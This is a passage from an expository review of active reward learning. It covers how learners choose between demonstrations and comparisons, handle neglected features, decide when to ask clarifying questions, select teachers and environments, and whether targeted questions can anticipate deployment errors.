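Some errors are consistently in one direction, so no value of β fits them. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A learner that treats their driving as a noisy version of what they want will learn too aggressive a style, and more demonstrations will only make it more confident in that style. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

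### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

The learner can also choose what kind of answer to ask for. Jeon and colleagues propose computing the information gain for each kind of feedback, subtracting a penalty if some kinds are harder to obtain than others, and asking for the kind that scores highest.

The researchers tested a simplified version on eight gridworlds of 25 by 25 squares, where three color values determined the reward of each square. The learner asked its questions on four of the gridworlds, and the researchers measured regret on the other four. Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more. A learner that could use both ended with lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer rounds than one limited to comparisons. It chose demonstrations early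 and comparisons later.

The simulated person in this test never made a mistake, which helps to explain the pattern. A perfect demonstration shows only which path is best. Once all the remaining reward functions agree on the best path between every available start and goal, another demonstration can't tell them apart, but a comparison still can, because it may show two paths that nobody would choose. The experiment also favored demonstrations by counting a demonstration and a comparison as equal effort, and by scoring a comparison by its less helpful answer but a demonstration by its average result.

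Bıyık and colleagues fix the order in advance in their method, DemPref, which forms a prior from a few demonstrations and then asks for comparisons chosen by information gain. They argue that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, because an unprompted demonstration is the same whenever it arrives, but the learner can choose a better comparison after seeing it. The argument is sound for one comparison. Over a longer series, greedy choices can combine badly, so starting with demonstrations is a sensible default but isn't guaranteed to be optimal. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently better by a small margin.

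Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. The table shows how many comparisons a learner without one needed to match a learner that had one demonstration and 10 comparisons:

| Simulated task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch robot arm | 20 |

When DemPref started with three demonstrations instead of one, it did better in Lunar Lander and, early on, in driving, but it learned more slowly on the Fetch arm. Good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm, and three poor ones concentrated the learner's prior on the wrong rewards. This happened even though DemPref gave demonstrations little weight, with a β of only 0.02.

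Fifteen people taught a physical Fetch robot in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better after the mixed training, and more of them would choose that system again. Although many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, participants didn't find the mixed system easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison. This version chose its questions by volume removal, which tends to produce pairs that are hard to tell apart.

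### Features that a demonstration neglects

A single β assumes that people are equally careful about everything. Someone guiding a robot arm with a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright and forget about the laptop beside it. Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), therefore give each feature of the task its own β:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

Here φᵢ(ξ) is the total of feature i, such as distance from the laptop, along the trajectory ξ, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behavior. A person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) and one who wasn't thinking about it (βᵢ = 0) give the same demonstrations, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

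Their method, ASQ, looks for neglected features and asks about them:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People hold a feature steady when they attend to it.
2. Compare the variation with simulated robots that were or were not pursuing that feature, and find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.
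3. Tell the person which features are unclear, and ask for new demonstrations with those in mind.
4. Learn from both sets, using a low β for the neglected features in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new demonstrations. For the other features, do the reverse.

In simulation, the learner started with 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then received up to five more. Whichever single feature was ignored, ASQ recovered the reward better than asking about random features. When two were ignored, the size of the advantage varied. Ignoring a feature didn't always make the robot's behavior worse. When the demonstrations ignored height above the table, the learned reward still led to good paths from the start, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the arm low.

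Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm. Before giving three new demonstrations per task, they heard nothing, watched the robot carry out what it had learned, or heard which feature it was unsure about. The table shows the average change in the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward selected, where 1 is the full range between the worst and best available:

| What the person got before demonstrating | Change in reward |
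|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behavior | −0.016 |
| The name of the unclear feature | +0.021 |

Extra demonstrations without guidance made the reward slightly worse. After watching the robot, people often misidentified what it had failed to learn. But the explanation helped only when combined with the method's last step. When Merker and colleagues gave all the demonstrations equal weight for every feature, the explained ones also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the feature weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing what people had been attending to, and we can reasonably assume that only if they were told what to attend to. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the effect of errors in the detection step.

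### Comparisons about the neglected features

Asking for another demonstration returns the work to someone who has already found that feature hard to show. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues ask for comparisons instead. They summarize what the demonstrations taught as a normal distribution over the feature weights, then edit it in three blocks:

| Features | Mean of the new prior | Precision (certainty) of the new prior |
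|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Neglected | 0 | 0, so any weight is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant to the task | 0 | Up to the typical precision of the well-demonstrated features |

For the last block, a language model judges each feature's relevance 10 times, and the precision is proportional to the share of "irrelevant" votes. The edit also removes correlations between blocks. The learner then chooses comparisons by ordinary information gain. Nearly all its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so it asks about those without a new acquisition function.

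They tested this in two simulated scenes, one with a utensil near a stove and one with a coffee cup near a laptop, with 20 combinations of neglected features. On average, the edited prior produced trajectories with 13.0% more reward than the standard method's after five comparisons, and 11.3% more after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had ignored both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

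The improvement came mostly from discarding bad evidence. Aiming the questions at the neglected features while keeping the original beliefs about them did worse, and so did correcting only the irrelevant features. A learner that keeps beliefs based on careless demonstrations has to use its first questions to correct them. But if a well-demonstrated feature is wrongly marked as neglected, the learner discards a good estimate and makes worse choices until the comparisons replace it.

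The learner can also tell the person which feature to focus on, then set β to zero for all the others when it interprets the answer. In simulation this helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed that the laptop mattered, but not how much compared with keeping the cup upright. The squares of the weights can add up to at most 1, so if the estimated laptop weight grows to 0.9, the cup weight can be at most 0.44. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the unclear features become settled, but they haven't tested when to do so.

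Real people benefited more from being told where to look. Twelve participants answered 10 comparisons for each of two tasks with the old and the edited prior, both with and without an explanation. The edited prior and the explanation helped by similar amounts, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations also lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

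With the standard prior, explanations hurt learning from simulated people but helped learning from real people. This is likely because simulated people weigh every feature properly without direction, so telling them to ignore some can only remove information, while real people have trouble watching four things at once. Some participants felt constrained, however, even though the study lasted only 10 comparisons per task. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. Participants overall showed no significant preference among the four versions.

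Answering comparisons also took less physical effort than correcting a robot arm by hand. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group who had corrected the arm rated theirs at 31.7. The difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not significant with 12 people in each group.

### Asking or acting

A good question can still be a nuisance. DemPref weighs information gain against a penalty for each question, so the designer has to convert people's time into bits. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* avoids this conversion by measuring everything in units of task reward. Its method, REVOIR, is for assistants built on language models, which often receive ambiguous requests. It compares two quantities:

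V(ask) = expected value of acting after the answer − burden of the question and answer

V(act) = expected reward of acting now − burden of the action + expected net value of a correction

The assistant asks only if V(ask) is larger. The last term applies only when the user can respond to a wrong action and let the assistant try again.

That term can reverse the decision. After the owner's one move down, the robot that assumes the correct β has an expected regret of 0.48 if it takes the dry route. Suppose a question has a burden of 0.3 and would get a reliable answer. The robot should ask if it can't take back its choice. But if the owner can redirect it in time, also at a burden of 0.3, it should set off without asking, because the owner would have to intervene in only 14% of cases, for an average burden of 0.04. This reasoning fails when a mistake does damage before anyone can correct it.

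REVOIR can't list every possible meaning of a request, so a language model proposes a few and scores how well each fits the conversation. The model then simulates how the user would answer a question under each meaning and estimates how much that answer would improve the assistant's next action.

In a test with ambiguous factual questions, rules based on information gain or remaining uncertainty led to answers about as accurate as REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method tested with a small Llama model to need fewer questions and corrections in total. Models that decided when to ask rarely did so, and asked even less when given more time to reason.

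The other test involved cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly tied with that assistant while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

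Language models or programs simulated the users in both tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but the tests can't show how soon a real person would tire of questions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can answer, the learner can also choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes the teachers share one reward function and differ only in β, which the learner knows. The learner picks comparisons at random, to isolate the effect of choosing the teacher. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a different query cost for each teacher and a procedure for estimating β, and applies the method to a vaccine-testing problem.

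The most reliable teacher is not always the most informative. In the log-determinant formula, the information from a comparison is proportional to β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the teacher prefers the first option. For an expert with β = 2 and a novice with β = 0.5, this gives:

| True difference in reward between the options | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
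| 4 | 0.001 | 0.026 |

When two options are nearly tied, one answer from the expert is as informative as 16 from the novice. At a difference of 1, it is as informative as about seven, so an expert who charges 10 times as much would be worth hiring only for closer calls. At a difference of 4, the novice's answer is about 20 times as informative as the expert's, because the expert nearly always picks the better option, while the novice's occasional mistakes show how large the gap is. These figures measure how much the learner finds out about the size of the difference. A robot that only needs to know which option is better should still prefer the expert if the two charge the same.

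The best teacher therefore depends on the question, and Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the two together. They also criticize using one β per person, since someone may be reliable on some subjects and careless on others. They describe a method that lets β vary with the type of conversation and selects conversation-annotator pairs by the log-determinant rule.

People can also disagree because their values differ, rather than their skill. If one owner minds mud and another doesn't, a learner that assumes they share a reward function will treat one of them as unreliable and consult that person less. Liu and colleagues argue that the designer must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a separate one for each person or group, or a compromise acceptable to all.

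## Choosing the environment or situation to ask about

In the mud problem, no number of trips with a detour penalty of 2 would show whether a reliable owner's penalty for mud is 4 or 9. If someone closes a gate and raises the detour penalty to 6, a single trip would show which it is.

Behavior in an environment can't reveal part of the reward if every plausible value of that part leads to the same behavior there. That part may concern something absent from the environment, such as lava, or something present that never affects a choice. The identifiability theorems show how much a second environment can reveal, but not which environment to pick when the learner can ask about only a few.

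### Binary search over tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward into two parts. One part, θ, such as a driver's courtesy to other road users, stays the same in every task. The other part, R, such as a reward for completing a parallel park, is specific to the current task and known to the designer. The person acts optimally for θ + R.

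They prove that two candidates for θ lead to the same behavior in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. A learner that can set any task can therefore find out everything about θ that affects behavior. Their method works like this:

1. Pick one state as a reference and set its θ to 0.
2. Build an environment where the person, starting from any other state, can either stay there forever or move to the reference state for good.
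3. Add a known task reward R(s) to each state s. The person stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative.
4. Change each R(s) to split the remaining range for θ(s) in half, and repeat.

If every θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. So few are needed because each task reveals the person's choice in every state. With 100 states, seven tasks involve 693 choices, so the method reduces the number of tasks but not the number of decisions. The same result holds when only the dynamics are changed and no rewards are added, though the proof is slightly longer.

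Real designers can't build every task they might want. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in any order, including the least helpful one. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of plausible values for θ and plans for the one at its center. Each mistake rules out half the ellipsoid, and the robot fits a new one around what remains. With d unknown weights, the number of mistakes is at most

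2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

For 10 weights and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. The robot may never learn θ in full. If the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration each time, so it doesn't need to learn the parts of θ that the task doesn't reveal. The guarantee suits a robot whose plans a person checks in advance, but not one whose first mistake could be dangerous.

Changing the task reward in a fixed environment is not always enough, because no added reward can reveal a preference about something the robot can't affect, such as the weather.

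### Getting more from one environment

A designer who can't change the environment can still ask about suboptimal behavior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward function for a program that buys flights. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. When she penalizes only the price, the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the $7 flight she wants. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one. The program then buys an overnight flight when it is given a different list.

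Their method treats Alice's reward function as evidence only about behavior in the environment where she tested it. If w is the function she chooses and r is her true reward, then

P(w | r) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behavior that w produces)

Alice's choice among reward functions follows the Boltzmann formula, with the functions as the options. If she can choose any function, her choice shows only which available behavior is best. The learner instead offers her a small set of functions, chosen by information gain, which may all lead to second-rate behavior. For example, one function would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight and another to buying an $8 flight that isn't overnight. Alice prefers the second function, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

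The researchers simulated designers who answered 20 questions, then measured regret in 100 new environments. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was to cross a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even choosing from small random sets of functions led to lower regret than choosing repeatedly from the full list of 10,000. Sets chosen by information gain did substantially better than random ones.

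Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. They suggest designing new environments to overcome this.

A learner can also invent situations and ask about those. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a learner trying to find out whether someone would divert a train, harming one person to save several. In common situations, one track is empty or the train's current track has fewer people than the other, so the person would act the same way whether or not they accept that trade-off. The informative situation has people on both tracks, with more on the current one. It is rare, but the learner can ask about it without putting anyone at risk.

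Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Let the robot act at random, and use the data to train a model of the states it may start in and how its actions change them.
2. Search for an imagined trajectory τ with the highest value of J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here J scores how useful a label would be, p is the model's probability for the trajectory, and λ sets how realistic it must be.
3. Ask the person to label each move as good, neutral or unsafe, and retrain a group of networks that predict the labels.

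If λ is zero, the trajectory may make no sense to the person, but if λ is very large, the search may find only ordinary behavior.

Reddy and colleagues wanted J to be the value of information, but the learner doesn't know where the robot will be used, and the calculation is impractical for complicated states. They instead use four substitutes and ask one question with each. The first looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree. The second looks for the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behavior that the learned reward favors by mistake. The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which brings up dangerous states. The fourth looks for trajectories unlike any the person has labeled.

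With simulated users, ReQueST performed at least twice as well as the alternatives. In a navigation task, its reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the robot never entered one. The alternatives didn't learn to recognize any, and their robots failed 75% of the time. These tests varied where the robot started but not the dynamics. The questions also depend on what the model that generates them has learned. If the robot never came across lava while acting at random, that model is unlikely to produce a question about lava.

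### When the learner doesn't know the dynamics

The methods above assume that the learner knows how actions change the state, or can learn this before it asks anything. Without that knowledge, it can misread a person's choice. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) describes a robot at a junction of four paths that lead to different objects, one of which is a treasure. The person advising the robot may want the treasure most but recommend another path because it is very hard to reach. A robot that doesn't know this would underestimate how much the person wants the treasure.

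They show that the error in the estimated reward for action a in state s is at most

A |π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)| + Σ V(s′) |T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)|

The hats mark the learner's estimates. The first term comes from the learner not knowing what the person would do, and the sum comes from it not knowing where the action leads. A and V cannot exceed the most reward available in the remaining steps.

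Their method, AceIRL, uses these errors to compute a confidence interval for each reward, then plans a route to explore where the uncertainty matters most. Earlier guarantees assumed that the learner could test any action in any state, but this robot has to travel to each state. Even so, AceIRL's worst-case guarantee is as good as for a learner that can jump to any state, and in simulations it did significantly better than simpler ways of exploring. However, AceIRL doesn't change the environment, so it recovers only the set of reward functions that fit the person's behavior there, which can still include very different rewards.

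### The environment where the robot would do worst

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner can change the environment by moving obstacles or altering the physics. It asks for a demonstration in the environment with the largest D(E), the expected regret of the best compromise policy.

If the mud penalty could lie anywhere between 0 and 16, D is 2 for a detour of 8 and only 0.07 for a detour of 14.5, so the robot asks about the detour of 8. Once D is zero in every available environment, the best policy for the average reward is optimal in all of them. The rule avoids wasting demonstrations on parts of the reward that don't matter in any of these environments. But D measures how much the robot could lose in an environment, which may differ from how much it would learn from a demonstration there.

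A maze with three goals and several strips of lava illustrates the rule. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. With mazes chosen by the rule, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. It did not find all the goals with three mazes whose walls were placed randomly.

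For larger problems, the researchers replace the posterior with a collection of separate reward estimates. They tested this version on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, giving every method 50 demonstrations. The learner could choose from 20 environments, and the researchers then tested the reward it learned in 10 others. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random behavior.

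| Task | Reward learned in chosen environments | Reward learned in random environments | Reward learned in one environment | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning in chosen environments beat learning in a single environment on every task, but it beat learning in random environments only in the maze and on Swimmer. Random environments did slightly better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but those differences are within the margin of error. On Swimmer, copying the expert's movements worked best, because the same movements succeeded despite changes in gravity and body shape.

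In the continuous maze, a learner trained on only one layout barely improved with more demonstrations, while one that chose new layouts reached about 65% of the expert's performance after 25 demonstrations.

### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues guarantee how many demonstrations their rule for choosing environments needs, which environment design did not. Their learner has a fixed list of environments with the same states and actions but different dynamics. In each round, it picks one and watches the expert complete m trajectories there. The reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. The expert gains a bonus for varied behavior and so follows a Boltzmann formula, in which η plays the role of β. The goal is to minimize the largest regret across the listed environments.

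Let V\*(θ; E) be the best total the expert can achieve in environment E, including the bonus. The information that E provides is the curvature of this total, meaning its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights:

H_E(θ) = ∇²V\*(θ; E)

The mud problem has one unknown, and the curvature is ηp(1 − p), where p is the owner's chance of crossing. The table below assumes that the true mud penalty is 9 and η is 0.5.

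| Detour penalty | Chance of crossing | Curvature | Approximate regret if the estimated mud penalty is off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 18% | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 14.5 | 94% | 0.028 | 0.014 |

One trip with a detour of 9 provides about as much information as nine trips with a detour of 2. An error in the estimate is also about nine times as harmful there, because for small errors

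Regret ≈ ½ × curvature × error²

So the same curvature determines both how much the expert reveals in an environment and how much a mistake about the reward matters there. A rule based on information can therefore also limit regret, although the two goals led to different choices in earlier examples.

Part of the agreement comes from the definition of regret, which includes the bonus for varied behavior, so the robot does best if it randomizes as often as the expert would. In the repaired two-state example, the robot already knew the best action in state B but not how often the person would take it. That uncertainty increases regret under this definition, but it doesn't hurt a robot that simply takes the best action each time. Some of these questions could still be a waste for such a robot.

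### The identifiable subspace and the selection rule

An environment has zero curvature along any direction of reward change it can't reveal, such as potential shaping. The remaining directions form the environment's identifiable subspace, which doesn't depend on the true reward. Combining these subspaces across all the listed environments gives the joint subspace U, which contains everything the learner could find out about the reward from them.

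After k rounds, the learner has accumulated information H_k, the sum of the curvatures of the environments it has used. The information gain left in E is

g_k(E) = largest eigenvalue of H_k^(−1/2) H_E H_k^(−1/2)

with the inverse taken within U. The gain is large if behavior in E depends on parts of the reward that the learner has seen little evidence about. The learner asks for its next demonstration in the environment with the largest gain. The experiments used the log-determinant instead of the largest eigenvalue.

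For example, suppose a robot can choose from three tracks, each with two surfaces. The penalty for pavement is known, and each trip gives one unit of information about the difference between the penalties of that track's two surfaces.

| Track | Trips so far | Gain now | Gain after one trip on the mud-or-gravel track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement or mud | 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Pavement or gravel | 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
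| Mud or gravel | 0 | 1.13 | 0.53 |

The learner picks the mud-or-gravel track. One trip there also nearly halves the remaining gain from the pavement-or-gravel track, because both tracks provide evidence about gravel. Even with a hundred more tracks made from the same surfaces, there would still be only two unknown penalties.

To connect the gain with regret, Villin and colleagues show that the true weights probably lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow where the learner has plenty of information and wide where it has little. If β_k is the ellipsoid's radius, measured using the accumulated information, then for every environment on the list

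Regret(θ_k; E) ≤ g_k(E) β_k²

The radius is the same for every environment, so the environment with the largest gain also has the largest bound on regret.

### The warm-up and active phases

The learner has to calculate the curvature from its estimate of the weights, so a poor estimate could make the gains badly wrong. It therefore begins with a warm-up phase in which it takes the environments in turn (round-robin). Once it has enough information about every direction in U, the curvature at its estimate is close to the curvature at the true weights. It then enters the active phase and follows the selection rule.

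The proof needs an extremely long warm-up. The information it requires in every direction rises with the fourth power of the trajectory length. With the experiments' trajectories of 100 moves, η = 20 and 90% confidence, this condition can't hold before about 16 million demonstrations, even if only one direction is unknown. The researchers instead treated the warm-up length as a setting to tune and used a third of their 100 demonstrations for it, so the guarantees don't apply to their experimental results.

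### What the two theorems guarantee

One theorem covers the environments on the list. Let n be the number of rounds, d_U the number of dimensions in U, and d\* a version of d_U that accounts for noise in the trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, every environment E on the list satisfies

Regret(θ_n; E) ≲ d\* d_U log(nm) log(ηd\*nm/δ) / (nm)

The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant. The theorem requires the warm-up to take at most half the rounds and m to stay below a fixed limit. Apart from the logarithms, the bound is inversely proportional to nm, the total number of demonstrations.

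The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. The proof has three main steps:

1. Each demonstration in the active phase increases the log-determinant of the accumulated information by an amount tied to the gain in the chosen environment.
2. The log-determinant can grow only slowly, because U has d_U dimensions and the information in each is limited. The average gain per round must therefore fall roughly as d_U/n.
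3. The learner always picks the largest gain, up to a constant factor, and the gain in any environment never rises. By the end, no environment can have a gain much above the average.

Round-robin has a similar guarantee, but with the number of environments in place of d_U. If only one environment out of 100 is informative, round-robin collects 99% of its demonstrations in uninformative ones.

The other theorem covers any environment E, including those not on the list:

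Regret(θ_n; E) = Õ(d\* d_U / (nm)) + O(g_⊥(E) B²)

Õ also leaves out logarithms, B is the largest possible length of the weight vector, and g_⊥(E) is the largest curvature in E along directions outside U. The second term is a bias that doesn't depend on n. It is zero if everything that matters in E also matters somewhere on the list, and otherwise only a different list can reduce it. If no training board has lava, the error in the lava weight could be as large as 2B no matter how many demonstrations there are.

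This theorem shows where errors in a new environment come from, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of their size. The O in the second equation leaves out a factor that can grow exponentially as the new environment's identifiable subspace moves away from U.

### Results in random environments and mazes

This method beat behavioral cloning on the random environments, which came in lists of 10. When the environments on a list were equivalent, the learner's choice made no difference. When they all differed by similar amounts, the active rule chose them about equally often, much like round-robin. The active rule helped most on uneven lists, where it concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to most of the others, along with the most isolated one.

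The table shows the worst loss in 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| How the learner picked environments | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |

On the uneven lists, the active rule reduced the loss by about a third compared with round-robin. But the choice of list mattered more than the rule for choosing from it. Round-robin on an evenly diverse list had a quarter of the active rule's loss on an uneven list.

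The warm-up made the results slightly worse, and on the uneven lists, the loss in the training environments rose steadily with the warm-up's length. A warm-up of a third of the budget increased that loss by about 15%, and using round-robin for the whole budget roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need a warm-up because it naturally starts with environments that reveal something new.

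The mazes had 49 squares and three goals where the robot could wait to collect a reward. Each list contained 100 mazes, from nearly empty to heavily walled. A learner that used the active rule from the start needed only 20 demonstrations to match round-robin's result with 100. A learner that began with a warm-up caught up with the first after about 60 demonstrations. The active rule also beat round-robin and environment design on shorter lists of five and 20 mazes. But the learner has to see some answers to choose well. When it picked the whole sequence of mazes in advance, it did worse than round-robin.

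About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls blocked every goal, yet the active rule often chose them. In a solvable maze, an expert who heads for a goal reveals little about the squares along the way. If the expert can move around but can't reach a goal, their movements would reveal any preference among the ordinary squares. An expert who wanders at random shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward. The learner treats the reward for each action in each square as a separate unknown, so this behavior settles many unknowns at once.

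An unsolvable maze can provide information if the expert has room to move. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed all unsolvable mazes as uninformative, but this is true only of those where the expert can't move. The result still depends on the expert wandering as the model predicts. A real person might give up and stand still, and the learner would take this as a sign that they like that square.

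### Limits of the method

These environments were small enough for the learner to list every state, and a program acted as the expert. The learner also knew each environment's dynamics and the features that determine the reward. Neural networks could supply features for larger problems. Villin and colleagues propose applying their curvature calculation to a network's last layer, but they haven't tested this.

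Computation also grows with the list, because the learner needs the best policy for every environment each time it updates the reward. Environment design takes even more computation. By round 20 on a list of 100 mazes, it has to solve on the order of 2,000 planning problems to choose the next maze, while the active rule reuses policies the learner has already calculated.

The learner must also know η. If the expert's true value is η_E, the mismatch adds regret of up to (η_E/η − 1)² times a constant that depends on the reward and the environments. For an expert half as reliable as the learner assumes, the first factor is 0.25. More demonstrations don't remove this error. The proof allows a mismatch of no more than about 0.0005% with the settings used in the experiments and a reward of the largest allowed size. The theory doesn't cover a perfectly reliable expert, because the curvature comes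 from the expert's randomness.

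## Can targeted questions cover deployment before errors appear?

At some point the learner stops asking, and the robot acts on whatever reward function it has. The hope behind active learning is that good questions will already have exposed the errors that matter. The argument has five premises:

1. Someone can pose the situations of deployment beforehand, or pose others that test the same parts of the reward.
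2. The true reward function is among the learner's candidates.
3. People judge an unfamiliar situation as they would on meeting it.
4. The learner is uncertain wherever its reward function is wrong.
5. The uncertainty that remains costs little once the robot optimizes its policy for the learned reward.

If all five are true, a learner that asks questions until its uncertainty is low has covered deployment, and no new situation will expose a serious mistake.

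### Posing the situations in advance

Deployment can differ from the questioning in several ways at once. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: the starting state, what the robot observes, how it carries out its chosen actions, the dynamics and the reward. On the muddy board, the robot might start on a new square, see through a dirty camera, have a controller that sometimes makes the wrong move, slip on ice, or have an owner who changes their mind about mud.

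Success after one kind of change is weak evidence of success after others. When Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms on gridworlds, the ranking depended on what had changed. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in what the agent observes or in how it carries out its actions. Villin and colleagues tested their learner on new dynamics, so its success there is little evidence that it could handle a change in observations, such as a dirty camera.

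Suppose a type of situation, such as a path with lava, occurs in a fraction p of deployed episodes and never in the pool of possible questions. If episodes are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the situation occurs | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
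| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A situation that arises on one trip in a thousand may not occur in a household robot's first 100 trips, but it almost certainly will if a fleet of 1,000 robots makes 10 trips each.

By then, the learner's posterior on the lava penalty has not moved. If every answer is equally likely whatever the lava penalty, Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of each possible penalty by the same number, and rescaling restores the prior. (This assumes that the prior treats lava as independent of everything else. If the prior links lava to mud, answers about mud do shift the estimate, but the shift is only as good as the designer's guess about the link.)

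For example, suppose the lava penalty is equally likely to be 1 or 100, and going round has a penalty of 20. The average lava penalty is 50.5, so the robot goes round, with an expected regret of 9.5. Questions about mud don't reduce that regret, however many the robot asks. A robot that gives unseen features a weight of zero would cross the lava instead, and its regret would be 80 if the lava penalty is 100.

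A learner can ask about a lava pit without anyone building one, either by describing it or by showing an imagined trajectory, as ReQueST does. It also doesn't have to ask about every situation if the reward is a sum over known features. For example, 10 kinds of surface can fill six squares in a million ways, but the learner has only 10 penalties to learn.

This reply is strong if the designer's list of features is complete. But the learner can't look for a feature that isn't on the list, and more questions of the same kind won't remove the resulting error.

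### Having the true reward among the candidates

When a list of features fails, an unfamiliar object is often the cause. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush for an art class and later has to decide what to do with molding clay. Its reward function is a weighted sum of features such as the arm's distance from particular objects. If "art supply" isn't one of the features, the robot may learn to pack paintbrushes and give the clay an arbitrary value. A robot that sees someone keep coffee away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water can damage.

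GIFT keeps the learned reward function and relabels the new objects:

1. A language model compares trajectories the person prefers with ordinary ones in the same scenes, and describes the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies".
2. When a new object appears, the language model judges whether it matters for that intent. If so, GIFT treats it as the training object that plays the same role. Otherwise, GIFT treats it as a distraction.
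3. The robot scores the relabeled trajectory with the old reward function.

The researchers tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks, with more than 50 objects split between training and testing. They measured how often each method picked the trajectory that a person with the true reward would prefer, using 250 pairs per scene. GIFT beat the next-best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks and by 20% on the two harder ones. The alternatives matched new objects to old ones by appearance, by name, or with a language model that wasn't given the intent. Matching by appearance wrongly paired a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by name wrongly paired it with a toothbrush. GIFT also chose the right objects on a physical Franka arm in two of the tasks.

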